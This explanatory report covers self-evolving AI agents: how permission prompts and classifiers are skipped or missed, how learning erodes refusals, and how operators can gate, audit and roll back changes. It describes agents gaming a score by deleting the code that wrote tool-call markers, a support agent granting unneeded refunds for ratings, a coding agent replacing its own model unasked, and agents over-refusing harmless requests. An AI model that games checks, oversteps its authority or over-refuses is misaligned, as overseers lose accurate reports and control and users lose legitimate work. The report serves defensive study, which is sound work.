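People also loosen the rules about when agents must ask permission. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds the same habit among 290 reports about agents and users' files. It counts user review as a factor in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking. The invoice agent's proposal to raise the threshold is much like these users' decision, since both remove a check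 because it interrupts the work.

None of this research measures how people handle proposed changes to an agent's rules. Such proposals should be much rarer than requests to run commands, and people may read them more carefully. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they see a danger, but they evidently don't approve plans automatically.

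Mistakenly approving a rule has longer-lasting effects than mistakenly approving a single command, because the rule changes every later session. A second approver would help less than it seems if both people skim. If each independently caught 13.6% of the harmful proposals, together they would catch only about 25%.

### Fewer requests and clearer ones

Developers can reduce approval fatigue by having agents ask for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure that a sandbox cut the number of prompts in Claude Code by 84%, because the agent no longer has to ask about actions that stay inside it. The sandbox helps only if the operator has set its boundaries correctly. Developers can also let users approve a whole plan instead of each step.

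Skipping checks on routine edits can also let rule changes through. Claude Code's auto mode allows edits inside a project folder without sending them to the classifier, because developers can review them later in the version history. An operator who copied this approach for a self-evolving agent would have to exclude the rule files. Otherwise, a changed limit could take effect in the next session, before anyone reviewed it.

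Asking people to write a policy in advance may not work either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies the participants wrote blocked fewer overreaching actions than either approving each action or leaving the decision to a model. A person had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions that took place.

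Ranking requests by risk helps people focus on the ones that matter, and the OpenClaw extension has an optional step that sorts pending proposals. At its most permissive setting, this step can apply small, low-risk changes without approval, but a person must still review any change to the meaning of an identity or rule file. An intermediate setting can only reject proposals, for example because they are duplicates or out of date.

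Claude Code's auto mode also sorts actions by risk. It allows actions that only read files and sends shell commands and other riskier actions to the classifier. Its default rules block an agent from changing its own permission settings. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier stopped only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as approved by the user. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

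The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. A person who reviews rule changes could similarly read the new text before the agent's reasons for it. The invoice agent's reasons would be persuasive because the 30 failures a month are real and the new threshold would remove most of them.

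A reviewer also needs to see what a change will do. Many permission prompts show a raw command, which may run a script whose contents the user never sees. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected the differences between old and new code were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without close review. The survey cannot establish whether inspecting the differences made developers more careful, since careful developers may do both.

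Even a clear display of the differences may not be enough for a person to judge a rule change. Raising the payment approval threshold from 5,000 to 20,000 euros alters only a few characters. The company's software could use past invoices to show the effect, for example that 36 more payments a month would go out without approval. If those payments averaged 9,000 euros, they would total 324,000 euros a month.

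Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, recommend that requests also state whether an action can be undone. The company could reverse the new threshold in seconds, but it might not recover a payment made in the meantime. They also recommend distinguishing between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. Otherwise, if the finance manager rejected a threshold of 20,000 euros, the agent might propose 15,000 the following week. People may repeatedly approve a request because they are tired, so the software should not treat a run of approvals as permission to stop asking.

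Human oversight, which the law requires for some systems, also needs checking from time to time. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else check long runs of approvals. The company could also use Anthropic's method, occasionally adding a harmful proposal that the software would never apply. If the finance manager approved it, the company would find out from a test, rather than from a real proposal, that the review had stopped working.

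A finance manager who saw the figure of 324,000 euros would probably reject the higher threshold and ask why the agent had proposed it. The agent had done nothing wrong on the nights when its requests timed out. The company could change the control code to record those invoices as waiting and keep the requests open until the office opens. This would stop the recorded failures without raising the 5,000-euro limit.

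## How self-modification can weaken an agent's safeguards

The finance manager could reject the higher payment limit because the agent had to propose it. But an agent can become less careful without proposing any change to its rules, for example by learning from past successes that it can skip a check. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 found this loss of caution in agents that learn from ordinary work, and related problems in agents that rewrite their own code or change the model they run on.

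### Misevolution through ordinary learning

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) define misevolution as self-evolution that takes an unintended course and leads to undesirable or harmful results, which can happen without an attacker. They studied changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of model calls that produces an answer). In most experiments, they compared the agent's safety test results before and after it had learned.

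One experiment used SE-Agent, a coding agent that distils strategies from its earlier attempts, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model. The agent initially refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. After three rounds of working on ordinary software bugs, it refused only 54.4% when its new strategies were in its context.

Another experiment covered 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent received a manually written record of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In one case, a medical agent given such a record told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Without the records, none of the seven models tested made an unsafe decision.

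In the workflow experiment, a program called AFlow searched for the best way to solve programming exercises. The winning workflow wrote three answers and selected one. Although nothing in the workflow looked dangerous, the selection step favored more detailed answers, so when a user asked for harmful code, it tended to choose a version that would do more damage.

Shao and colleagues then tried adding a short instruction. For agents with a memory, the instruction was to treat past experience as a reference and decide for themselves, and for the workflow's selection step, it was to consider safety.

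| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding strategies in memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Coding strategies in memory | Harmful requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Past feedback in memory | Unsafe decisions | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

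The instruction recovered about 20% to 38% of each loss. The 71.8% figure measures how strongly agents follow a misleading record. People wrote the records, so the figure does not show how often agents would build up such a record themselves.

Shao and colleagues simulated 100 customer-service conversations and found some evidence that self-modification can weaken an agent's safeguards. The agent's behaviour stayed stable until about round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. The researchers tested the agent on only ten requests every ten rounds, so they could not measure the size of the change precisely.

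Models trained on tasks they had generated also became less safe, and two of them declined gradually over 200 training steps. SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer, no longer refused harmful instructions or avoided phishing sites. Additional safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

The results for tools are harder to interpret. In 25 cases, an agent could create a tool for one task and then reuse it for another where a flaw in the tool might cause harm. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks went wrong. But an agent that wrote a new tool for the second task might have made the same mistake, so the figure does not isolate the effect of reuse.

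Agents were also poor at recognising malicious code in software they found online. The best model refused only 7.28% of 371 projects with hidden malicious code. When Shao and colleagues told it to assess each project's safety first, it refused 69.0%.

### Why stored success leaves out caution

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how self-evolving agents may save interactions that earned good feedback and retrieve them for similar tasks. If the agent skipped a check, the saved interaction includes the steps that led to success but not the reasons for the check.

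Suppose the invoice agent normally asks a supplier to confirm any change of bank account. It once skips this step by mistake, pays the new account and closes the invoice without triggering an error. It then saves the shorter procedure, which looks faster and just as successful. If one account change in 200 is fraudulent, there is about a 90% chance that the next 20 will all be genuine, and each genuine change will make the check look unnecessary.

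A separate team, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), found the same general effect in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They let agents learn only from harmless tasks on websites and in a simulated home, then gave them harmful ones. Across seven models and three safety tests, the share of harmful tasks that the agents carried out rose in all 21 combinations, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points. Some of the smaller increases could be due to chance, but chance alone would rarely move every result in the same direction.

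Longer instructions can also change a model's behaviour, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the agent's stored experience with extra general instructions of the same length. On a web safety test, a GPT-4o agent carried out 37% of harmful tasks before learning, 51% with its experience, and 38% with the extra instructions. The content of the experience therefore mattered more than its length. Retrieving more experiences at once made GPT-4o less safe, even though each one was harmless on its own.

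Part of the increase came from greater competence. Sometimes an agent had previously failed at a harmful task only because it wrote its commands in the wrong format, and it learned the right format from experience. This was the main cause of 38.9% of the newly unsafe responses that Zhao and colleagues examined for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the simulated home, though it was usually a smaller factor on the web. In the other cases, experience had mostly strengthened the agent's tendency to act.

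An agent can also save examples of harmful requests it refused. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, this reduced unsafe behaviour but made agents refuse some harmless requests. For example, an invoice agent with many saved examples of suspicious account changes might stop paying suppliers who had simply changed banks.

### Unsafe steps inside useful skills

Verifier-as-Gatekeeper screens out contaminated skills that lower an agent's success rate. But a skill can work well and still contain an unsafe step. For example, a project setup procedure might send private settings to an outside address. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents write such skills and later follow them when nobody has asked for anything harmful.

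Mao and colleagues gave each agent 18 tasks, half of them malicious, and had it update its skills after every three. The agent then received three harmless tasks in a new session. They erased everything between tasks except the skill library, so any new harm in the last session had to come from a skill. They tested 21 combinations of four agents, including Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, with several methods of writing skills. All 21 produced unsafe skills, and 15 led to harm in the new session.

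Planted experience can therefore steer what an agent learns. The experiment does not show how often this would happen in normal use, where far fewer than half of the tasks would be malicious. All the agents used the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, and other models might refuse more of the original requests.

Mao and colleagues also built a safeguard, SafeEvolve. When an agent writes a skill, a reviewing model marks unsafe passages, and a second component can delete or narrow them but cannot add text. When the agent later looks for a skill, SafeEvolve ranks the candidates by usefulness and risk. It also retires skills that repeatedly lead to harm. In tests on OpenClaw, SafeEvolve reduced the rate of harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%.

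SafeEvolve also made the agent less useful in the new session because removing an unsafe step sometimes broke the rest of the procedure. A second version accepts a repaired skill only if it still works on a small set of harmless tasks. This version reduced harm by 16.0 points and kept the agent's success rate within 1.3 points of its level without the safeguard.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

An agent that rewrites its own code can change how it works more deeply than one that only adds skills. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system of coding agents that modify themselves as follows:

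1. The archive starts with one simple coding agent.
2. The system selects a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants.
3. The parent reads its test logs, proposes an improvement and adds it to a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks, starting with ten and adding more if it does well.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

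An ordinary gate would discard an agent that scored lower than its parent, but two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their parents.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on a subset of SWE-bench, the collection of software bugs. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying models did not change. For example, the agents had improved their file-editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best.

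Zhang and colleagues then gave the system a different goal, to stop a model from falsely claiming to have used tools. The software put markers in the record whenever the agent called a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the scoring program treated them as an imitation of a tool call and lowered the score.

One variant reached a perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The scoring program then found no imitations, but the model could still invent tool calls. Another variant reduced the problem without removing that code, but scored 1.67. A system that selected by score alone would therefore have chosen the first variant.

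Zhang and colleagues hid the scoring functions from the agents. This made cheating less frequent than when the functions were visible, but did not prevent it. They found the cheating by examining the change to the code.

The experiments ran in isolated environments with time limits, and the archive recorded each agent's lineage. Zhang and colleagues report no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour, but they warn that selecting agents with a benchmark that does not measure safety could increase unsafe behaviour over successive generations.

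### Hyperagents

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns test results into instructions for the next change, and the agents cannot edit it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this limit in *Hyperagents*, a paper on work done at Meta. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent rewrites both the task agent and itself.

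They tested hyperagents on two unusual tasks. In the first, an agent read machine-learning papers and predicted whether a conference had accepted them. In the second, it wrote the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table shows median test scores from five runs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| System | Paper review | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
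| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by people | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |

The starting score of 0.0 on paper review makes the gain look larger than it was. The initial agent failed because it did not answer in the required format, while an agent that guessed in the right format would get many of the yes-or-no decisions right. The difference between hyperagents and the version that people adapted was not statistically significant, but hyperagents did not need anyone to adapt them.

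On the full Polyglot benchmark, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to that of the original Darwin Gödel Machine.

Some of what the meta agents learned helped on a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Meta agents from the earlier experiments, kept unchanged during this test, produced graders with a median score of 0.630 within 50 rounds, while the initial meta agent's graders scored 0.0. The experienced meta agents had written their own tools for tracking results and recording which changes had worked.

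In a longer comparison, hyperagents with this earlier experience reached 0.640 after 200 rounds and those without it reached 0.610. The difference was not significant. Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the experiments do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

The agents' code ran in containers with limited computing resources and no general internet access. The agents could not see the final test tasks, people oversaw the experiments, and the software logged every prompt, tool call and code change. In the main experiments, the agents could not change the scoring or how parents were selected. Zhang and colleagues warn that such safeguards may become harder to maintain if systems change faster than people can examine them.

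### A coding agent that replaced its own model

A coding agent may also retrain its model if the company hosts the model itself. The security research company Irregular tested this in September 2026 in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*. One open-weight model powered both a coding agent and an application the agent maintained. The application translated plain-language requests into a fictional database language called kelp, and at first it got every test query wrong.

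Irregular told the agent that users were receiving incorrect results and asked it to fix the system. The agent traced the problem to the shared model. Although nobody had told it to train or replace a model, it fine-tuned the shared model on new examples and replaced the version used by the application and by future copies of itself.

Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to the model's weights and training tools, and less likely when the application's code offered a clear way to fix the problem. Capable models proposed fine-tuning even when neither the task nor the existing code suggested it, but they could not always complete the replacement.

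Irregular also showed that a model updated this way could memorise sensitive information and repeat it later without access to the original source. Fine-tuning removed a refusal the model had learned. Each change affected every service and coding agent that used the model, so a repair to one application could weaken safeguards in others.

An agent's normal work can include training models and deploying software, and an operator may have authorised both without expecting the agent to combine them. Irregular recommends controlling whether an agent may change the model at all, and separately evaluating and approving any model it produces. The invoice agent cannot change its model because an outside vendor hosts it. If the company hosted the model itself, it could let the agent propose training examples but not replace the weights.

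### A model that edits its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), Fan, He and colleagues reported that a model could improve itself without ordinary training. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, access to its weights and its graded answers to practice math problems. The model wrote code to inspect and change the weights, and could run itself up to 20 times to examine its internal states or compare its answers with and without an edit. The software blocked the usual training methods.

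The best edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, and another raised it to 61.3%. In five of the eight sessions reported for this procedure, the model withdrew its edit because it did not predict a benefit. Every session began with the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate across sessions.

Much of the improvement probably came from finishing more answers. The original model sometimes repeated itself until it ran out of space, in one case writing the same sentence 549 times. After the edits, this happened less often.

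Smaller versions of the model did not improve themselves. The 2-billion-parameter version made no edit, and the 4-billion version made harmful edits but withdrew them. The 9-billion version submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. In that session, the model alone decided whether to submit the edit, without a separate test. For the larger model's best results, the software first checked each edit on problems the model could not read.

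The preprint measures accuracy and whether the model finishes its answers, so it does not show whether the edits affected refusals. Fan and colleagues call for every self-made model to be evaluated, including for safety, and want each one "confirmed by a person before it is used", as quoted in The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). Irregular's results support the call for safety evaluation, because an edit meant to improve one task could also remove a refusal.

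### Keeping the gate out of the agent's reach

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a system that optimises itself may also change its own safety mechanisms. An operator can prevent direct changes by keeping the gate, its test tasks and its decisions where the agent has no write access. A locked folder like the one NVIDIA describes could hold the test tasks and scoring code.

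The Darwin Gödel Machine's perfect score came from a gap in this kind of separation. The agent could not see the scoring functions, but it could change the code that produced the records they used. The gate therefore needs its own record of what happened. For example, the invoice company could take payment records from the bank instead of from a log that the agent's code writes.

The agent also should not be the one to accept its test result or deploy the changed version. The 9-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that ruined it, and Irregular's coding agent could deploy the model it had trained. A separate process could run the test and install only versions that pass.

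Keeping these parts fixed might prevent useful changes, but there is little evidence so far that it hurts performance much. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents rewrite the method for selecting parents. The median score was 0.491, compared with 0.532 for a fixed, human-designed method, but the difference was not significant. The agents still could not edit the scoring, so the experiment tested only changes to the selection method.

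An agent can exploit a badly chosen measure even when the measure is kept separate from the agent. The customer-service agent never tampered with its ratings, but it learned to raise them by giving unnecessary refunds. Zhang and colleagues similarly point out that hiding test tasks from hyperagents prevents them from learning the answers but does not stop them from exploiting weaknesses in the training score. They recommend using several measures of performance, regularly updated tests and human oversight.

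### Testing safety separately from success

A single overall score can rise while an agent becomes less safe. Suppose a gate uses 90 ordinary tasks and 10 harmful requests that the agent should refuse. The old version completes 54 of the ordinary tasks and refuses all 10 harmful requests, for a score of 64. The new version completes 63 ordinary tasks but refuses only 5 harmful requests. Its score is 68, so the gate would accept it.

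Mao and colleagues found this conflict in practice. Learning new skills increased success on harmless tasks in 15 of their 21 combinations, but in 17 of the 21 it also increased the share of malicious tasks that the agents carried out. An operator who compared the methods only by success on harmless tasks would have missed the increase in malicious tasks.

The invoice company's separate tests for its payment limits would catch some losses of this kind. They should also cover unconfirmed bank accounts and genuine account changes that the agent should process after confirmation. Without the genuine cases, an agent that refused every change would get a perfect score, and the company would not notice excessive refusals like those Zhao and colleagues observed.

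Ten harmful requests would also be too few for a reliable test. An agent that carried out 10% of such requests would refuse all ten about 35% of the time. If it carried out 2%, the test would need about 150 requests to have a 95% chance of catching at least one failure.

### Rechecking the whole agent

An agent's refusals can also decline through bio-creep, in which small tolerated losses add up. Suppose an agent refuses 99% of harmful requests and each change lowers this rate by one percentage point. In a test with 200 harmful requests, one change would lead to two fewer refusals on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After 20 changes, the agent would refuse about 40 fewer requests than the original, a loss that the same test would almost certainly detect.

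The company should include safety when it compares the current agent with the original. The test should use the agent's current memory, skills, rules, workflow and model together. In Shao and colleagues' workflow experiment, generating several answers and choosing one looked harmless, but it made the agent more likely to behave unsafely when it received a harmful request.

A check after every 20 accepted skills could miss changes to memory, which often take effect without passing through a gate. The customer-service agent in the simulation became unsafe after it learned from a refund, even though nobody had approved a new skill. The company could count memory entries as changes too, or run the safety test on a fixed schedule regardless of how many changes the agent reported.

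The first check should come soon after an agent begins to learn. In Zhao and colleagues' continuous learning experiments, unsafe behaviour rose sharply at the start and then stayed high. Safety declined more gradually in the self-trained models in Shao and colleagues' study, so later checks are needed too.

An operator can limit this accumulation by starting each revision from an approved version, much as Fan and colleagues returned to the original weights for every session. The agent then cannot build on its latest improvements until they have passed the full test. If the operator instead lets changes accumulate and the agent fails a recheck, the cause could be any change made since the last recheck it passed, or a combination of them.

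## Undoing a bad change

When an agent fails a full recheck, its operator has to undo something, often before anyone knows which change did the harm. The operator can delete the faulty skill, delete it along with everything the agent derived from it, or restore a saved copy of the whole harness. Each method requires records kept beforehand.

### Three ways to go back

An operator only has to know which skill is faulty to delete it, though a stored copy makes it possible to restore the skill if the diagnosis is wrong. Deletion does not correct other skills that repeat the mistake. Suppose the invoice agent wrote a credit-note skill with its original invoice skill in context, and copied the instruction to treat the full stop as the decimal mark. Correcting or deleting the invoice skill would leave the credit-note skill wrong.

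To remove the descendants too, the operator needs a record of what the agent had in its context when it wrote each later skill. According to Shang and colleagues, existing skill libraries don't keep one. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, also counts summaries, edited rules and cached plans as descendants.

Restoring a snapshot, a stored copy from an earlier date, works even if nobody knows the cause of the fault, as long as the snapshot is older than the fault and includes the part that went wrong. A copy of the skills folder, for example, cannot reverse a bad memory entry. Restoring a snapshot also discards every good change made since.

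### The rollback experiment

Shang and colleagues tried the first two methods on the agent that had collected skills without their gate, Verifier-as-Gatekeeper. The agent's success rate had fallen 12.3 points, from 62.3% in round three to 50.0% in round five. Deleting the eight skills they identified as harmful sources recovered 1.7 points. Deleting those skills and their descendants recovered 6.7 points, which left the success rate 5.6 points below its round-three level.

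One of the eight was a skill for resolving conflicts in git, a program that tracks versions of files. The agent wrote this skill in round three and based two more on it in round four, for merging and rebasing (two ways of combining changes). Both remained after the original was deleted, and the agent failed four of the seven git tasks in the final test. This shows how a flaw can persist after its source is removed, but the failures are weak evidence of harm, because the same model with only its three starting skills failed 68% of all the test tasks.

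Shang and colleagues conclude that no later operation can reverse contamination. Their experiment supports this only for selective deletion. The ungated agent never removed skills, so all 105 from round three were still there in round five. Restoring a snapshot from round three, or deleting the 74 skills added since, would bring back that round's pool and therefore about its 62% success rate. The agent would lose any useful skills among the 74 and would still fall short of the gated agent's 72%.

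The restored agent would probably score a little below 62%, because that was the best of five noisy results. The snapshot would probably contain the git skill, since the agent wrote it in round three. If the agent resumed learning from there, it could derive the same two skills again. The operator should therefore delete the known sources from the restored copy before restarting the agent.

A restored agent also has no memory of what went wrong. *AgentRewind* (2026) and *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describe systems that go back to an earlier point within a single task. Both restore the agent and its environment but keep a memory of the failed attempt. The second system also counts how often it has returned to each restore point without success, and gives priority to points with lower counts. An operator could similarly keep a note about the bad skill outside the snapshot.

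The sizes of the recoveries are uncertain. Each score comes from 150 runs, so the 5-point difference between the two kinds of deletion is seven or eight runs. Even if all the runs were independent, two equally good sets of skills would differ by at least that much by chance nearly 40% of the time.

### What survives a deletion

Controlled tests on agent memory give clearer evidence that derived material survives the deletion of its source. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) put an invented secret in an agent's memory, had software summarise the memory, and then deleted the original record. When asked directly, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct revealed the secret in about two thirds of cases. It never did so in matched runs where the secret had not been in its memory.

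That summary copied the records word for word, which makes it an easy case. In a harder case, the secret survived only as parts in separate records, along with a public rule for joining them. Three models still reconstructed the secret 62% to 99% of the time. Removing or rebuilding every summary that drew on the deleted record ended the leaks in the settings tested, but the software had a complete list of those summaries.

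Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, describe a way to save some of the descendants. MemoRepair works as follows:

1. It follows recorded links from the faulty item to everything that the agent produced from it, directly or indirectly.
2. It withdraws all of these items from service.
3. It selects the items to rebuild by maximising total value − λ × total cost, where λ sets how much cost matters. It can select an item only if it also selects the affected items needed to rebuild it.
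4. It rebuilds the selected items from unaffected material and from items it has already rebuilt.
5. It returns an item to service only if the item passes its checks and everything it depends on has passed too.

Six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of affected items in service. MemoRepair left none because it is designed to withdraw them all first. It restored only 5.1% to 45.1% of the candidates for rebuilding, depending on the benchmark and the kind of change. Rebuilding everything possible would have restored only slightly more and used more resources. An operator who removes all descendants can expect to lose many of them permanently.

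MemoRepair also needs nearly complete records. When Zhao and colleagues deleted 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, and when they deleted 5%, 61.8% did. One missing link can prevent the software from finding everything beyond it. The figures are roughly what you would expect if the software could find an item only when about 19 links were all intact (1 − 0.99^19 ≈ 17%).

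*Stashbird* (2026) removes less. For each fact in an agent's memory, it stores the set of conversations that support it. When a conversation is deleted, it takes that conversation out of the set and removes the fact only if the set is then empty. This suits a fact such as a supplier's address that appears in three conversations. It is riskier for a skill, because a faulty instruction stays in the text as long as other sources support the rest.

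### A provenance record for the invoice skill

A provenance record holds the information needed to find a skill's descendants. This one describes the second version of the invoice skill:

```
Skill:                Read a supplier invoice
Version:              2 (replaces version 1)
Content hash:         SHA-256 4c1f...a97e
Source trajectories:  invoices 0412, 0415 and 0419, all failed
Skills in context:    Read a supplier invoice, version 1
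                      Match a purchase order, version 3
Test results:         3 of 3 failed invoices now correct
                      60 of 60 earlier invoices still correct
                      5 of 5 trial invoices correct
Approver:             replay gate, no person required
```

The hash shows whether anyone has changed the text since the tests. If one of the source invoices turns out to be forged, the company can find every skill the agent learned from it. To find the descendants of a faulty skill, the software lists every skill written with that skill in context, then every skill written with one of those in context, and so on until the list stops growing. The control code should write the record, because an agent could leave something out.

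The list will include skills that did not inherit the fault. For example, version 2 of the invoice skill counts as a descendant of version 1, even though the agent wrote it to correct that version. Deleting descendants automatically would delete the correction too, so it is safer to withdraw them and retest each one.

The record should also distinguish skills the agent opened from those that were only available. Shang and colleagues define a descendant as any skill written while the source was in context. Their ungated agent had its whole pool in context, so by that definition all 74 later skills descend from the git skill. Removing them all would have been almost the same as restoring round three. Their clean-up recovered much less, so they presumably used a narrower list.

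### What current tools store

The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) concludes that ungoverned skill libraries accumulate procedures faster than ways to check or revoke them. Hermes Agent has more of these controls than many research systems. Its maintenance program, the Curator, never deletes the skills it archives. It saves a copy of the skills folder before merging skills and keeps the two newest copies by default. Hermes saves the current state before restoring a copy, so the owner can undo the restoration.

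Hermes also keeps a ledger of changes to skills. Each entry records who made the change (the agent, the Curator or the owner), the session if known, and a hash of each affected file before and after. Hermes also stores the old contents, so the owner can undo one change without affecting other skills. But if Hermes fails to write an entry, the change still goes ahead. Once the ledger passes 5 megabytes, Hermes may drop the oldest entries.

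The ledger doesn't record which skills were in context, so an owner would have to work out a skill's descendants from session records. The "created_by" field doesn't help either. Nous Research calls it "a policy flag, not a provenance claim", because it determines which skills the Curator may manage, regardless of who wrote them.

Some research systems keep fuller histories. *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026) keeps every old version on disk but runs only the newest, and it records each decision and review score. *SkillWiki* (2026) links each skill to its sources, test records and earlier versions, which comes close to the record above. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stores the statistics behind each decision to keep or remove a skill, so an outsider can check it later. However, it removes a skill only once there is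 enough evidence, so a harmful skill stays in use until then.

Snapshot features differ in what they cover. Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* describes copies of the files an agent works on, and Nous Research's *CLI Commands Reference* describes a backup of a whole Hermes installation. NVIDIA's *Backup and Restore Workspace Files* covers Hermes agents that run in NemoClaw, NVIDIA's sandbox. Google's *Rewind sessions for agents* explains how to rewind a single session in its Agent Development Kit (ADK).

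| Feature | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Curator snapshot | Active skills | Archived skills, memory and rules |
| Hermes checkpoint | Files in a project folder | Files over 10 megabytes; anything in a container |
| Hermes full backup | Configuration, skills, sessions and data | The program's own code |
| NemoClaw snapshot | Identity file, session database and other workspace state | Credentials and settings that NemoClaw can recreate |
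| ADK rewind | State and files of one session | Data shared between sessions; outside systems |

Hermes checkpoints are off by default, and full backups and most NemoClaw snapshots are made only when someone runs a command. An operator who relies on the defaults may therefore have no usable copy to restore after a fault.

A copy may also be too recent. If the Curator merged skills every week, its two snapshots would go back about two weeks at most. A skill that fails only at the end of the month could be in both. The company could avoid this by also keeping one full backup from each month.

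Restoring the files may still leave traces of the bad state. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists places where they can remain, including session history, unfinished memory writes and the cache on the model's server, which holds intermediate results for text the model has already processed. In an audit it reports, cached results from an abandoned attempt changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the request no longer contained the abandoned text. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case.

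### Finding the harmful change

If nobody knows which change did the harm, the operator can bisect the version history, as programmers do to find bugs:

1. Start with the last version known to work and the current version, which fails.
2. Test the version halfway between them.
3. If it works, search the later half. If it fails, search the earlier half.
4. Repeat until only one change is left.

Each test halves the number of suspects, so finding one harmful change among N takes log₂ N tests, rounded up. That is 5 tests for 20 changes, 7 for 100 and 10 for 1,000. The versions must be snapshots of the whole harness, since a search through skill versions alone would miss a change in memory.

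A fault that appears only some of the time takes more runs to find. If the harmful version always misreads a certain invoice and good versions never do, each version tested needs only one run, and the search through 100 changes takes seven runs. If the harmful version misreads the invoice only half the time, running each tested version eight times reduces the chance of missing the fault in a harmful one to 0.4%, and the search takes at most 56 runs.

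A general decline is much harder to trace. If the success rate fell from 60% to 50%, each of the seven tests would need about 590 runs, or roughly 4,100 in total, for a 95% chance that all the results are right. The operator should therefore first look for a task that reproduces the failure reliably. It also helps to retest the last version known to work, because if it now fails too, the cause is probably outside the harness, such as a new model version from the vendor.

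Bisecting assumes that one change caused the fault and that every later version has it. *HarnessX* (2026), which describes a system that edits its own harness, reports a case where the first assumption failed. The system's gate rejected any edit that made the agent fail a task it had solved before. Five similar edits in a row passed the gate, but the sixth led to a 14.0% drop in performance. The paper attributes the drop to interactions that had built up over the earlier edits.

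A version search would identify the sixth edit as the cause. The operator can check this by removing only that edit from the current version and rerunning the test. Even if performance recovers, the interactions from the first five edits remain, and the next similar edit could cause another drop. HarnessX stores a restore point for every edit, so its operator could go back to the version before all six edits.

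### Payments and messages stay sent

Rolling back the harness does not reverse what the agent has already done in the outside world. Suppliers keep the payments they received, customers have read the messages, and other companies' records stay changed. In ADK, developers are responsible for restoring any outside system that an agent's tools have changed.

Restoring a snapshot can even make the agent repeat an action. Suppose the company saves a snapshot on Monday evening, the agent pays 20 invoices that night, and the company restores the snapshot on Thursday. If the snapshot includes the payment queue, those 20 invoices will appear unpaid, and the agent may pay them again. *ACRFence* (2026) surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found that none guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. The company should therefore keep its list of completed payments outside the snapshot.

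Somebody also has to find and correct the mistakes the faulty version made. If each trajectory records the skill version in use, the company can list every invoice that version handled. At 20 invoices a night, a version that ran for 15 nights leaves 300 to check. The company can pay the rest of an underpaid invoice, but it can recover an overpayment only if the supplier or the bank cooperates.

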